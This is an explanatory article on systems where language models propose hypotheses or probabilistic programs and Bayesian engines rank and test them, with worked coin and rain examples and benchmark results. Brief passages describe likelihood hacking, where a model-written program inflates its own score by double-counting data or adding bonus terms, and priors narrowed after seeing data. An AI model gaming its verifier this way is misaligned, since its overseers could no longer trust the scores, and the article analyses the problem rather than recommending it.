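# Failure modes of systems where language models propose and probabilistic programs verify

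## What does it mean for a language model to propose and a probabilistic program to verify?

In a propose-and-verify system, a language model (the proposer) writes candidate answers, such as scientific hypotheses, plans or code, and a separate procedure (the verifier) scores or tests them. Some of these systems build the verifier on a probabilistic program, which is code that defines a probability distribution over unknown quantities and data. The verifier then consists of the probabilistic model, the inference engine that runs it, and the rule for accepting, ranking or rejecting candidates.

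*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist studying how a drug slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme, and both explanations can fit the first measurements equally well. A language model can write an equation for each explanation, and perhaps for others the scientist had not considered. A numerical engine can then fit the equations and calculate how strongly the measurements favour each one. Bayesian comparison over a fixed list cannot find an explanation missing from the list, so the language model proposes candidates, which are only guesses until the engine fits them to data.

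The verifier usually returns a probability that depends on assumptions a person or a language model wrote, so "verify" overstates what it does.

### Sampling and observing

An ordinary program takes inputs and computes an output. A probabilistic program adds two operations, as van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, explain. *Sample* draws an unknown quantity at random from a stated distribution. *Observe* ties the program to data: it declares that a value somebody really saw came from a stated distribution, and the engine records how probable that value was. Here is a program for a coin that lands heads, heads, tails, where "bias" means the probability of heads:

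```
bias = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
observe(heads, Coin(bias))
observe(heads, Coin(bias))
observe(tails, Coin(bias))
```

The code, read from top to bottom, describes how the data might have arisen. The inference engine works backward from the data to calculate which values of the unknown could plausibly have produced them. Languages such as Stan and PyMC come with general-purpose engines, so a user writes only the model. Before such engines existed, each new model often needed its own hand-built inference algorithm.

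The sample line sets the *prior*, which is the distribution of the unknown before any data arrive. The observe lines set the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the data for one particular value of the unknown. The *posterior* is the distribution of the unknown once the data are in. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the *marginal likelihood*. The marginal likelihood, also called model evidence, is the probability that the program gives to the observed data, averaged over every value of the unknown with the prior as weights. It is only a normalizing constant when estimating the bias of the coin, but it serves as the score when comparing two programs.

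### Three flips of a coin

Two candidate programs could account for the same three flips, heads, heads, tails. One program describes a fair coin and has no unknowns. Each flip has probability 1/2, so the sequence has probability 1/8.

The other program is the one printed above, with a uniform prior on the bias. If the bias is *p*, the sequence has probability *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Averaging over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives

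∫ *p*²(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

If both programs were equally credible before the flips, the posterior weight of the fair-coin program is 1/8 divided by the sum of 1/8 and 1/12, which is 0.6, and the uniform-prior program gets the remaining 0.4. A system can predict the next flip by averaging the two programs' predictions with these weights. The fair-coin program gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the uniform-prior program gives 0.6 after updating on the three flips, so the weighted average is 0.54.

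The fair coin wins because the uniform-prior program's marginal likelihood is an average over all possible biases. A bias of 2/3 would give the sequence a probability of 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than the fair coin's 1/8. But the average also includes biases such as 0.1, which gives a probability of only 0.009, and these pull it below 1/8. Marginal likelihood therefore penalises unneeded flexibility without a separate penalty term. The preference here is slight, a factor of 1.5, or about 0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of natural-log probability, equal to a factor of about 2.72).

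The weights are also easy to change without changing the data. If the prior covers only biases between 1/2 and 1, the marginal likelihood of the flexible program rises from 1/12 to 11/96, which raises its weight against the fair coin from 0.40 to 0.48. Yuh and colleagues write that evidence depends on the prior as well as on the functional form. Adding a third program to the original pair also changes the weights. If the third program fixes the bias at exactly 2/3 and all three have equal priors, it gets the highest weight, 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the fair coin and 0.23 for the uniform prior. It ranks first because somebody chose 2/3 after looking at the flips, and a proposer that reads the data can do the same in less obvious ways.

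Posterior weights are relative to the candidate pool, the finite set of models that the verifier compares at a given moment. In a pool of two models, a weight of 0.6 means that a model has a 0.6 probability of being right, assuming one of the two is.

### Weighting guesses

The integral for the coin takes one line of algebra. For most useful models nobody can solve it exactly, so engines approximate it by drawing guesses and weighting them. Importance weighting is the basic method:

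1. Draw guesses for the unknown from some distribution that is easy to sample from, called the proposal distribution.
2. Give each guess a weight: its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the probability with which the proposal distribution produces it.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The weighted guesses now approximate the posterior, and the average of the undivided weights estimates the marginal likelihood.

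If the guesses come from the prior itself, the prior cancels and the weight is the likelihood. Three draws from the uniform prior on the coin's bias might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their likelihoods are 0.032, 0.125 and 0.128, which average 0.095. The exact answer is 0.083, and more draws would close the gap. However many draws there are, the proposal distribution must be able to produce every value that has nonzero posterior probability. Weighting corrects for values that are guessed too often or too seldom, but it can't correct for values that are never guessed.

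The language model supplies guesses, each of which is a whole program. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, write 1,024 Stan programs for most of the problems in the study. He ran inference on each program that compiled and weighted its predictions by its estimated marginal likelihood. One problem was to predict from a 22-day record of rain whether it would rain the next day. The 960 programs that ran gave a plain average of 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because a single program that tracked dependence across several days received most of the weight.

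The language model's probability of writing a given program cancels out of these weights because it serves as both the prior over programs and the proposal distribution. This is convenient, since some commercial providers do not disclose such probabilities. It also means that the prior gives more weight to programs the language model writes more often, so a program it writes forty times counts forty times. Domke shows that the number of programs needed for a given accuracy grows steeply when the language model rarely writes the ones that the data favour.

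Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the same work over several rounds. The system keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles. In each round it *resamples*, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. It then *revises* the survivors and *reweights* them against the data. Van de Meent and colleagues compare the resampling step to natural selection.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk et al., 2026) presents ModelSMC, in which each particle is a scientific simulator written in code. The language model receives a program, some of its ancestors and feedback on how they performed, and writes a revision. ModelSMC weights particles by an estimate of the marginal likelihood and copies some unchanged to save computing time. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva et al., 2026)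 applies sequential Monte Carlo to data that arrive one item at a time. After the numbers 30, 31 and 33, the leading particle may be the rule "numbers around 30". When 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow, the language model can revise it to "multiples of three".

Sequential Monte Carlo can also run inside a single candidate. Yuh and colleagues use it to average over the parameters of each equation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does the same, then weights the models in its finite pool by listing them all.

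Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their sampler, ModelSMC, approaches the true posterior over programs as the number of particles grows. The proof assumes that the language model can produce every program with positive posterior probability, that marginal likelihoods are exact, and that two more technical conditions hold. The working system instead estimates likelihoods with a trained model and steers its proposals with feedback. Its runs are also small compared with ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, which uses between a hundred and a hundred thousand particles. The experiments on a model of a neuron had a budget of about 150 newly written programs per run.

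*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) correctly notes that the quality of the proposals affects practical efficiency but not the guarantees for the exact posterior. Those guarantees offer limited reassurance because no system computes the exact posterior over all programs. With 150 guesses, the quality of the proposals can determine whether the system finds a good program at all.

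A small pool can also make the result depend on the order in which the data arrive. The approximation by Piriyakulkij and colleagues has this property, although the exact posterior for the number rules does not. An early 31 can anchor their system to "numbers around 30" even after later numbers point to multiples of three. They wanted this effect because people show it too, but it would be an inference error in a system meant to find the truth. Cutting the particles from 70 to 20 reproduced the stronger anchoring of distracted people.

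### Ranking, testing and proving

People use "verification" for at least three different activities, and a system can do well at one while doing nothing about the others.

*Ranking* compares candidates with each other. Examples include the coin calculation and the posterior weights in the systems of Domke, of Wahl and colleagues, and of Yuh and colleagues. Ranking always puts some candidate first, even when all of them are bad. If the first fifty of a hundred flips are heads and the last fifty are tails, the fair-coin program gives the flips eight times the probability that the uniform-prior program does, and it gets a posterior weight of 0.89. But both programs treat the flips as independent, which is implausible when all the heads come before all the tails.

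*Testing* compares one candidate with the data. Simulate a hundred flips from the fair-coin program and the result will switch between heads and tails about fifty times. The real sequence switches once, so the program fails, whatever its rank. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, argue that programs written by language models need tests of this statistical kind, because such a program can compile, run and pass every ordinary software test while it assumes, say, a bell curve for data full of extreme values. Their battery includes the following:

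- posterior predictive checks, which compare simulated data with real data as in the example above
- held-out predictive density, which measures how much probability the fitted program gives to data it was not fitted on
- simulation-based calibration, which draws an unknown from the prior, simulates data from it and examines whether inference recovers the unknown as often as it should
- diagnostics of whether the sampling algorithm explored the posterior properly

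*Proving* establishes that a property holds in every case. Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs line by line, do this for mathematics and software. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) points out that the language model writing the proof does not need to be trusted, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq accepts only derivations that follow its formal rules. However, the check does not cover the choice of statements to prove. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of verification methods for language models, notes that in one method using the proof assistant Lean, the kernel checks the proofs but the language model still supplies the statements.

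Existing proofs about probabilistic programs cover narrow properties. For three flips, for example, the probabilities that a program gives to the eight possible sequences must sum to 1. The uniform-prior program gives 1/4 each to three heads and three tails and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences, so its probabilities do. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, prove that every program in a restricted language they designed has this property, but a program that has it can still describe the coin incorrectly.

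Most systems that pair a language model with a probabilistic program rank candidates, and some also test them. Their output is evidence for a candidate given certain assumptions, so it matters where those assumptions come from.

### Who writes the scoring model?

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) sorts the checks in its field by whether they rely on a human-written reference model, another language model, or a mathematical solver. Systems with probabilistic programs can likewise be sorted by what their checks rely on, which gives two main arrangements.

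In the fixed-model arrangement, people write the scoring model in advance and the language model supplies only the candidates. Piriyakulkij and colleagues come close to this in their experiments on number rules. The language model writes each rule as a sentence and a short Python function. The researchers set the prior and the likelihood, so a poor rule cannot change the penalty for a mismatch with the examples. The prior favours short sentences, and the likelihood favours functions whose output matches the examples.

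In the written-model arrangement, as in Domke's system, the language model writes the probabilistic program, including the prior, the likelihood and the choice of variables. Only the inference engine and the data are independent of the language model. As Karwowski and colleagues describe it, a trusted mechanism computes the score by running an untrusted program.

Some systems fall in between. In Yuh and colleagues' system, the language model writes the equation, and fixed rules assign each parameter a prior according to its role. For instance, a coefficient that may be negative gets a standard normal distribution. The type of likelihood is fixed for each task.

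The written-model arrangement is the weaker check, because a marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the candidate program itself. The language model that writes the program therefore also determines which data count as surprising. A wide noise term makes outliers less surprising, and a well-placed prior raises the score, as the move from 1/12 to 11/96 showed. If every candidate program treats the days of a rain record as independent, comparing the programs will not test that assumption. A program can also report a score that is not a probability, by counting the same data twice or adding a bonus term. This is called likelihood hacking, and it is possible only in a language that lets a program's author control how its score is computed.

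The data still constrain the outcome, because a program that gives them low probability will lose to one that gives them higher probability, whoever wrote the programs. How much protection this provides depends on what the language model was given before it wrote the program. Domke's language model received a description of the problem and the format of the data but not the values, so it could not tailor a program to them. In the system of Yuh and colleagues, the language model receives the accumulated observations, and the engine scores the new equations on those same observations. The design is reasonable, since a scientist also looks at where the old model failed before proposing a new one, but it makes the scoring less independent of the proposal.

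A fixed scoring model doesn't guarantee truth either. Someone has to foresee the problem well enough to write the model, which rules out many of the open-ended questions people want a language model for. If that person's assumptions are wrong, the verifier will judge every candidate by the same faulty standard. The one advantage of a fixed model is that its errors have a different source from the proposer's, so the two are less likely to share a mistake.

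### Where an error can enter

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, by Wong, Collins and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model turns a story about a sports event into code before inference begins. A sentence about who lost a canoe race becomes an observation, and a question about an athlete's strength becomes a query. A language model also scores the draft translations, and the system uses only the best-scoring draft. If that draft names the wrong winner, the inference engine will compute its answer correctly from a false result. Because even the data pass through the language model, the inference engine is the only independent part of such a system.

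Errors can enter at six places, and the coin is enough to illustrate each:

| Place | What goes wrong | Example with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The program answers a different question from the user's | The user suspects the person who flips the coin, and the program estimates the bias of the metal |
| Proposal | The right candidate never enters the pool | No program lets a flip depend on the one before |
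| Model | The assumptions do not match how the data arose | The prior excludes biases below 1/2, and the coin favours tails |
| Inference | The engine approximates the right quantity badly | Three draws give 0.095 where the exact answer is 0.083 |
| Test | The check looks at a feature that the error leaves unchanged | A check on the share of heads passes fifty heads followed by fifty tails |
| Score | The reported number stops measuring fit | A program counts each flip twice, and its probabilities for the eight sequences no longer sum to 1 |

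## How do current systems divide the work, and does the numerical check help?

Statisticians propose a model, fit it to data, look for places where it fits badly, revise it, and repeat. In current systems, a language model proposes the models and does most of the revising, while a numerical engine fits them. The engine has improved results on average when it fits a dozen models and chooses among them, though not on every kind of problem. It has not reliably helped when it fits one model at a time.

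### From BoxLM to BoxingGym

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, automated the whole loop in a system called BoxLM, after the statistician George Box. Each round had three steps:

1. GPT-4V, a model from 2023 that reads images as well as text, received the data as a plot or a table, usually with a description, along with the best programs so far. It wrote several new programs in PyMC.
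2. PyMC fitted each program and scored it, either by marginal likelihood or by held-out predictive density, leaving out one observation at a time.
3. A second call to the language model received the best programs, their scores, and the means and variances of their predictions. It wrote a criticism in plain language, which went into the next round's prompt.

The researchers compared BoxLM with programs that human experts wrote for four real datasets. They repeated the comparison on simulated versions of the data, with and without labels for what the numbers meant. BoxLM matched the expert program in nine of the twelve comparisons.

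Two of the three failures involved counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. Because the labels identified the data as an animal population, BoxLM wrote a logistic growth curve, a textbook model in which a population rises towards a ceiling. That curve cannot reproduce the decline at the start of the record. Its score was below the expert's by 31 nats on the real counts and 49 nats on the simulated ones. Without labels, BoxLM fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the simulated counts, and the gap shrank to 6 nats.

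The third failure occurred when the labels were removed from data on death rates at twelve hospitals. Without them, BoxLM wrote an ordinary regression instead of a model that treats the hospitals as related, and the regression scored 24 nats below the expert. Background knowledge therefore helped on this problem, though it had hurt on another. In both cases the engine could give the poor program a low score, but the language model still had to propose a better one.

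Li and colleagues did not compare BoxLM with a language model making predictions on its own, so their results do not show what the engine added. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. Its benchmark has ten simulated environments, including the growth of sea cows, the spread of an infection and people's choices between money now and money later. Each environment runs on a PyMC program that the agent cannot see. The agent chooses up to ten experiments, observes a noisy result from each, and then predicts new outcomes.

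Two agents used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. One worked only in ordinary language. The other, Box's Apprentice, also wrote a PyMC program three times during the ten experiments, and the engine fitted it. In a separate test, each agent explained its findings to a "novice", another copy of GPT-4o that had to make predictions from the explanation alone. For this test, Box's Apprentice wrote only one program, after the tenth experiment. Every condition had five runs.

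Gandhi and colleagues scaled the errors so that zero is the error from always guessing the average outcome, and negative numbers are better than that. When the agents received a description of the problem, Box's Apprentice had a higher average error than plain GPT-4o in seven of the eight environments where both have results, and tied in the eighth. On the falcon counts, its error was 0.04, against −0.57 for plain GPT-4o. Many of the other gaps were no larger than the spread between runs.

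The results were different in the explanation test, where the novice did slightly better with Box's Apprentice's explanations in six of eight environments, always by less than the spread, and much worse in the other two. Two more environments have no results for Box's Apprentice because GPT-4o could not reliably write working PyMC code for them.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that adding a statistical model gives no consistent benefit. They read the programs and found that Box's Apprentice tended to choose overly simple forms, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, because it had so few data points.

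Box's Apprentice wrote one program at a time, so the engine estimated parameters but never compared rival programs. If the program was a straight line, for example, the engine had no fitted curve to compare it with. The experiment therefore tested fitting but not ranking, and it used a language model that is now more than two years old.

### Bayesian Model Discovery, step by step

Yuh and colleagues cite the BoxingGym result as a reason to connect the parts more closely. Their system, Bayesian Model Discovery, dates from October 2026 and uses Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike Domke's system and ModelSMC, which work from a fixed dataset, it also chooses what to measure next. Its candidates are equation families. A family is a functional form with unknown parameters, such as a straight line with any slope and intercept. The system works as follows:

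1. **Propose.** The language model writes twelve families from the first few observations and three more in each later round. On most tasks, a family may have up to six coefficients and fifteen operators. The language model also labels each coefficient with the role, such as "positive", that sets its prior.
2. **Fit.** The engine runs sequential Monte Carlo on each family, with two sets of 500 particles, to infer its parameters and estimate its marginal likelihood.
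3. **Rank.** The engine keeps the twelve families with the highest marginal likelihoods, converts these into posterior weights, and averages the families' predictions.
4. **Experiment.** The engine searches for the experiment that should be most informative, and the system runs it.
5. **Report back.** The engine refits the pool with the new result. It sends the language model the data, the weights and each family's residuals, which are the gaps between predictions and observations. If the residuals of a straight line form a curve, for example, the next proposal can bend the line.

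Every fifth round, the language model may also ask the engine to refit up to two families that had dropped out of the pool.

In one run, none of the initial families was correct, and more data alone would not have added the correct one to the pool. After nine observations, the language model proposed the true form, 1 − e^(−*kx*). That family received the highest weight, fell behind another candidate for a while, and later regained the lead.

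Yuh and colleagues tested the system on four simulated benchmarks: ChemBench (enzyme reactions), BoxingGym, ForceBench (motion under unknown forces) and NewtonBench (altered physical laws). On all four, it finished with a lower average error than direct prediction by the language model and than earlier agents. The main earlier agent in the comparison was LLM-AutoSciLab, which fits the language model's hypotheses by regression. Box's Apprentice was also included on BoxingGym. Every method used Claude Opus 5.5, so a stronger language model does not explain the advantage. The BoxingGym comparisons with earlier agents are incomplete because they cover only the runs in which those agents produced usable predictions: ten of fifteen for Box's Apprentice and eight of fifteen for LLM-AutoSciLab.

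The feedback in the last step also seems to help. The researchers ran versions in which the language model received the weights, the residuals, both or neither. On ChemBench and ForceBench, the final error was lowest with both and highest with neither. The engine still fitted and ranked the families in every version, so the gain came from better proposals and the experiments they led to.

### Choosing the next experiment

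The system picks experiments by *expected information gain*, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty, averaged over the possible results. Suppose the two explanations of how a drug slows an enzyme each have a weight of 0.5. The scientist can add a large amount of the molecule the enzyme acts on and see whether the reaction speeds up again. Suppose the chance of recovery is 0.9 if the drug competes with that molecule and 0.1 if it attaches elsewhere.

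Before the experiment, the overall chance of recovery is 0.5, so the uncertainty about the result is 0.693 nats. If the scientist already knew which explanation was right, that uncertainty would be 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is how much the scientist should expect to learn about which explanation is right. If both explanations gave the same chance of recovery, the experiment would reveal nothing about which one is right, however uncertain its result.

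Results can also narrow down the parameters within a family. Yuh and colleagues add the two kinds of information together. If *Y* is the result, *M* the family and Θ its parameters, then

I(*Y*; *M*, Θ) = I(*Y*; *M*) + I(*Y*; Θ | *M*).

The first term on the right is information about which family is correct. The second is information about the parameters, averaged over the families by weight.

In an early set of runs, choosing experiments at random instead of choosing informative ones left a final error twice as high on ChemBench, almost six times as high on BoxingGym and about 400 times as high on ForceBench. The ForceBench figure does not look stable. In the newer runs, the informative experiments reduced the ForceBench error much faster at first, but the other methods had nearly caught up by the end.

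Lower error also did not guarantee well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. In one early run on an enzyme problem, 90% prediction intervals contained 90% of held-out values after randomly chosen experiments, as intended, but 77% after experiments chosen by information gain, because the intervals had become too narrow.

The calculation also depends on the pool, because the engine simulates possible results from the families already in it. The engine therefore does not rate an experiment higher if the result might prove all of those families wrong.

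### How much each part adds

The full system differs from direct prediction in several ways at once. To separate them, Yuh and colleagues ran a test with fixed data and a fixed pool. For each of 217 runs they collected 20 observations at randomly chosen settings. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the first ten and proposed eleven families. The researchers then added the true family to make twelve. Four methods received the same twelve families and all 20 observations:

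- **Direct prediction:** the language model predicts new results itself.
- **Explicit model:** the language model picks a family and writes down parameter values, and a computer calculates the predictions.
- **Bayesian fitting:** the family is the one the language model picked, but the engine infers the parameters.
- **Evidence-based selection:** the engine fits all twelve families and uses the one with the highest marginal likelihood.

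The table gives each method's error relative to direct prediction, then how often the chosen family was correct. The language model chooses the same family for the explicit model and for Bayesian fitting.

| Benchmark (runs) | Direct prediction | Explicit model | Bayesian fitting | Evidence-based selection | True family, chosen by language model | True family, chosen by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
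| ChemBench (90) | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| BoxingGym (27) | 1.000 | 0.868 | 1.388 | 0.667 | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| ForceBench (30) | 1.000 | 0.230 | 0.174 | 0.036 | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| NewtonBench (70) | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| Overall (217) | 1.000 | 0.613 | 0.369 | 0.214 | 79.3% | 84.8% |

Averaged across benchmarks, each step reduces the error, and the last method's error is 4.7 times lower than direct prediction's. This is the clearest evidence so far that the numerical part of the system adds something a strong, recent language model does not supply by itself. However, the results vary widely between benchmarks.

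ForceBench accounts for much of the gain. The overall error is a geometric mean that gives each benchmark equal weight. Without ForceBench, the four values would be 1.00, 0.85, 0.47 and 0.39, a 2.6-fold improvement overall. Most of that improvement would come from Bayesian fitting, and writing down an explicit model would add fairly little.

On BoxingGym, Bayesian fitting predicted worse than direct prediction, with an error of 1.388. The language model had picked the true family in only 5 of 27 runs, so the engine was usually fitting the wrong equation. With the same equations, the language model's own parameter values reduced the error to 0.868, possibly because it could choose any values that fit the data, while the engine was also constrained by its standard priors. Careful fitting did not make up for a poor choice of family, but using the marginal likelihood to choose the family halved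 the error.

Evidence-based selection made results worse on NewtonBench. The language model identified the true family in 63 of 70 runs and the engine in 55, and the prediction error rose slightly. On ChemBench, the language model was correct in 89 runs and the engine in 87. The engine improved results only on BoxingGym and ForceBench, where the language model had chosen badly. Overall, the share of correct identifications rose from 79.3% to 84.8%, a net gain of 12 runs (22 gained and 10 lost). These percentages weight every run equally, and 160 of the 217 runs come from ChemBench and NewtonBench. If each benchmark had equal weight, the rise would be from 64% to 80%.

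The priors may be part of the problem. The formulas *ax*/(*b* + *x*) and *x*/(*c* + *dx*) describe the same set of curves when all the constants are positive. But the engine assigns priors to the coefficients as written, so the two versions can get different marginal likelihoods from the same data, as Yuh and colleagues acknowledge. A correct law can therefore get less weight because of how the language model wrote it.

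In a more extreme example, an earlier experiment by the same researchers supplied the correct equation for a difficult enzyme reaction, so the engine only had to estimate its constants. It used 27 stored sets of 63 observations. One constant had a true value of 50. The engine's median estimates ranged from 10.7 to 27.6, and all 27 of its 90% intervals excluded 50. The median prediction error was about 3,000 times higher than when the researchers also supplied the constants. The researchers attribute the failure to the combination of prior, equation, data and inference method. The prior is a likely cause, because the one that the main ChemBench runs use for positive coefficients gives values above 50 a probability of less than one in ten thousand.

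The researchers put the true family in every pool, so the test measures how well each method recognises a correct answer when one is available. It does not measure how often Claude Opus 5.5 would have proposed that answer or what evidence-based selection does when every family is wrong, and it leaves out the choice of experiments and averaging over families.

The runs of the complete system come closer to testing this, because the language model had to find the true family itself. The system recovered exact equations on all four benchmarks, while LLM-AutoSciLab recovered none on three of them. These results still exclude targets that the permitted operators cannot express, which removed 6 of the 15 ForceBench runs. The recovery rate alone also does not distinguish failed runs in which the language model never proposed the right family from those in which the engine rejected it.

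### Calling the language model only when a check fails

Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent*, from August 2026, divides the work in much the same way but calls the language model less often. Yuh and colleagues ask for new families after every experiment. Murphy's system first tests the current best model against the latest result, or against all the data so far, and requests new models only if the error is too large. It therefore tests candidates as well as ranking them. In one enzyme problem, the current best model failed the test at the 6th and 15th observations. After the second failure, the language model proposed a model that sharply reduced the error.

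The two systems also give the language model different information. Yuh and colleagues replaced variable names with neutral labels and, except on ForceBench, withheld the description of the problem. Murphy's system gives the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the scientific context. This is closer to how a scientist would use such a system, but a familiar setting can also lead the language model to propose the wrong textbook model, as it did with the falcons.

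For experiments, Murphy's system looks for settings where the models' predictions disagree most, which approximates the information gain about the model. On the enzyme tasks it replaces the full marginal likelihood with a quicker approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters) + (number of parameters) × log(number of observations).

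A lower BIC is better, and half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the difference in their log marginal likelihoods. With 25 observations, an extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by at least 1.6 nats to be worth adding.

On ChemBench, Murphy's system needed fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab or direct prediction to reach a given error. The comparison covers only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which the LLM-AutoSciLab variant gave usable results at every stage. Murphy's pool of candidates began with nine standard reaction mechanisms, and nine of the benchmark's 57 problems use standard mechanisms. In those problems, the right equation may have been in the pool before the language model proposed anything.

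Murphy's system did not always do better than LLM-AutoSciLab. In one problem, the reaction rate followed a power of the concentration. After 15 observations, Murphy's system selected a curve that levels off, with an error of 0.115, above the benchmark's limit of 0.05. LLM-AutoSciLab had found approximately the right power law, with an error of 0.018.

A test on simulated neurons shows how much depends on what the engine can represent. Real neurons fire somewhat irregularly because their ion channels open and close at random. Murphy compared four versions of the engine using the same proposed models and experimental data. Two included this randomness and two treated the neuron as deterministic. Within each pair, one version used sequential Monte Carlo to estimate the marginal likelihood and the other used BIC.

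The versions with randomness predicted much better, whichever way they estimated the marginal likelihood, and the assumption about noise mattered more here than the precision of the score. For one type of neuron, the error was 0.38 with randomness and sequential Monte Carlo, and 7.41 with deterministic equations and BIC. All four versions did better overall than direct prediction by the language model.

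The systems also handle priors differently, and neither approach is safe. In Murphy's system, a parameter has a uniform prior, and the language model may choose its bounds after seeing the data. *Model Discovery Agent* warns that narrow bounds around a good fit can inflate the marginal likelihood, just as restricting the coin's bias to values above 1/2 would after seeing mostly heads. The system of Yuh and colleagues uses fixed priors, which largely prevent this but can exclude the true value, as may have happened with the enzyme constant of 50. Murphy suggests setting the bounds from physical units before any results arrive, or scoring newly proposed bounds only on later data.

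### Keeping the scorer in human hands

In all the systems described so far, the language model writes at least part of the model that produces the score. But in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), people write all the scoring rules. That paper builds on *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), which showed how to treat constrained writing as Bayesian inference.

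The language model's probability for a text *x*, *p*(*x*), acts as the prior. Human-written checks give the text a score, Φ(*x*), which acts as the likelihood. Some checks return only 0 or 1, and others can return values in between. The system tries to sample texts with probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × Φ(*x*), so a good output must be likely under the language model and also pass the checks.

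Each particle here is an unfinished text, rather than a complete program as in ModelSMC. After the language model extends the texts by a word fragment or a line of code, the system uses the checks to reweight them and then resamples. If a query names a column that isn't in the table, the system can therefore discard it before the language model finishes writing it.

Loula and colleagues tested this with ten particles on four tasks. In every task except data science, a grammar check also kept the output in a valid format. The table compares the language model alone, the model with the task check applied only to finished outputs, and the model with the same check applied during writing. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard measure of how drug-like they are.

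| Task | What the task check does | Language model alone | Check at the end | Check during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan | Simulates a known plan and tests whether its result fits the stated goal | 0.063 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | Tests whether the partial molecule is valid | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data science code | Runs the code on a test case and looks for crashes | 0.213 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
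| Database queries | Tests whether the columns belong to the tables | 0.531 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The checks improved results on all four tasks, and applying them early helped further on three. On those three tasks, small models using the full method outscored models more than eight times larger. The task checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per word fragment. The experiments used Llama models from 2024, and stronger models that make fewer of the mistakes the checks catch may gain less.

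Loula and colleagues also measured whether outputs with higher weights were more accurate. On the planning task, the correlation between weight and accuracy was 0.14 with the grammar check alone and 0.79 when the plan simulation was added. The simulation supplied information that the language model's probabilities lacked. On database queries, the correlation was 0.81 with or without the column check, so the check added little information about which queries were correct.

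For data science code, the correlation reached only 0.37 even with the full method, and nearly 60% of the output was still wrong. The language model could not change the check, which people had written, but the check detected only crashes, and code can run without crashing and still return the wrong answer. The planning check was much more informative because the task supplied a correct plan to simulate. An agent that still has to find a plan would not have one.

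## What happens when the language model does not propose the right hypothesis?

The verifier can only weigh the hypotheses that the language model proposes. If the right one is missing, the verifier divides all the probability among wrong ones, and the resulting weights give no sign that it is missing.

### Why the weights give no warning

Domke's rain record shows how this happens. It covers 22 days, eight of them rainy, and the rain comes in spells, with two wet days, then five dry, three wet, nine dry and three wet. Suppose the pool holds two programs, one in which the probability of rain is 1/2 every day and one in which it is unknown but constant, with a uniform prior. The first program gives the record a probability of about 1 in 4.2 million and the second about 1 in 7.4 million, so with equal priors their posterior weights are 0.64 and 0.36. The weighted average of their predictions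 gives a 0.45 probability of rain on the next day.

Both programs treat the days as independent. For this problem, Domke's language model often wrote programs in which the chance of rain depends on whether it rained the day before. One program of this kind gives the record a probability of about 1 in 460,000. Adding it to the first two gives it a weight of 0.85, lowers their weights to 0.09 and 0.05, and raises the forecast to 0.64.

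With only the first two programs in the pool, the posterior weights looked like mild uncertainty between two reasonable models. Each weight is a candidate's share of the pool's total, so the weights add up to one even if both programs are poor. The marginal likelihoods give little warning either, because any particular sequence of 22 days is improbable. One in 4.2 million is low, but even the best of the three programs gives this sequence a probability of only 1 in 460,000. Without a better program for comparison, it is hard to tell a poor score from a normal one. More data may not help, since it tends to shift the weight towards whichever wrong candidate is least bad.

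### How many programs are enough?

The obvious precaution is to sample more programs. Domke works out how many a system needs when the language model's own habits serve as the prior:

1. For each program, take the ratio of its posterior probability to the probability that the language model writes it. This ratio equals the program's marginal likelihood divided by the average over everything the language model might write.
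2. A sampled program counts in the final answer in proportion to its ratio. If a program has a ratio of 1,000, the answer depends heavily on whether that program happens to turn up, and how often.
3. The variance of the answer between repeated runs therefore grows with the average of the squared ratio, and shrinks in proportion to the number of programs sampled.

Write *q*(*m*) for the probability that the language model writes program *m*, *p*(*m*) for its posterior probability, and *N* for the number of programs. Let δ be the most that any one program's prediction can differ from the correct average. For large *N*,

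variance ≤ (δ²/*N*) × Σ *p*(*m*)²/*q*(*m*) = (δ²/*N*) × (1 + χ²).

The last term, χ², is the *chi-squared divergence* between the posterior and the language model's distribution. It is zero when the two are identical.

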